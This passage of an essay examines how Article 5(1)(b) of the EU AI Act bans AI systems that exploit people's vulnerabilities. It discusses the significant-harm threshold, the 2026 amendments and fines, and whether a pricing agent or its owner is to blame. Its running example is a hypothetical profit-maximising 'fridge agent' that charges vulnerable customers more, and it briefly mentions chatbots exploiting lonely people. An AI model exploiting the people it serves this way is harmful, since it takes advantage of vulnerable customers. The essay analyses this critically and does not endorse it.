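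The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of what philosophers call exploitation. The Act doesn't define "significant harm", but the guidelines say that the effect on each individual must be significant. An extra 200 might be significant for a family behind on their rent. A shop that took an extra 2 from each of a million poor customers would probably escape the ban, though it would gain 2 million. The ban is also hard to apply to deals that leave the victim better off, like the one in the pit, unless we measure harm against a fair deal instead of no deal. Consumer protection law doesn't require significant harm and may cover some of these cases.

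The list of vulnerabilities is limited too. The guidelines say that loneliness isn't a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely. A chatbot that exploits lonely people might still break the separate ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a).

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions. The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). On 2 December, Article 5 gained bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

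A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described incidents at AI labs as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules. That suggests regulators had not yet brought a major case about exploited vulnerabilities.

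### Blaming the tool

Many people would say that the fridge agent is only a tool, and that a tool can't exploit anyone any more than a crowbar can commit burglary. They might add that accusing the agent lets the owner escape blame.

The comparison with a crowbar is convincing for a table of prices, but weaker for an agent that chooses what to tell each customer and may be able to charge less when someone gives it a reason. Even if such an agent can exploit people, its owner may still be to blame, just as two people who rob a bank together can each be fully responsible. When Carroll and colleagues write about what AI systems intend, they say they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers".

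*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we can attribute intentions to an AI system based on what its designers or users intend, what the product is for, or its foreseeable effects, as in negligence law. It acknowledges that this is harder when a system acts independently of its designers. This approach helps decide which people to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that the system has intentions of its own, and a system whose intentions all come from people may just be a tool.

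The agent, its developer and the shop's owner could be answerable in different ways. We can ask the agent to explain its prices, and someone can retrain it or switch it off. The developer can stop rewarding it for profit alone. The owner can refund her customers, which the agent can't do. Article 5(1)(b) covers both placing a system on the market and using it, so it can apply to the developer and the shop.

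The owner asked for as much profit as possible and kept the money, though she may still say that the algorithm set the price. An afternoon would have been enough for her to compare what different customers paid. If she makes the comparison now and changes nothing, even Ferguson would call her an exploiter.
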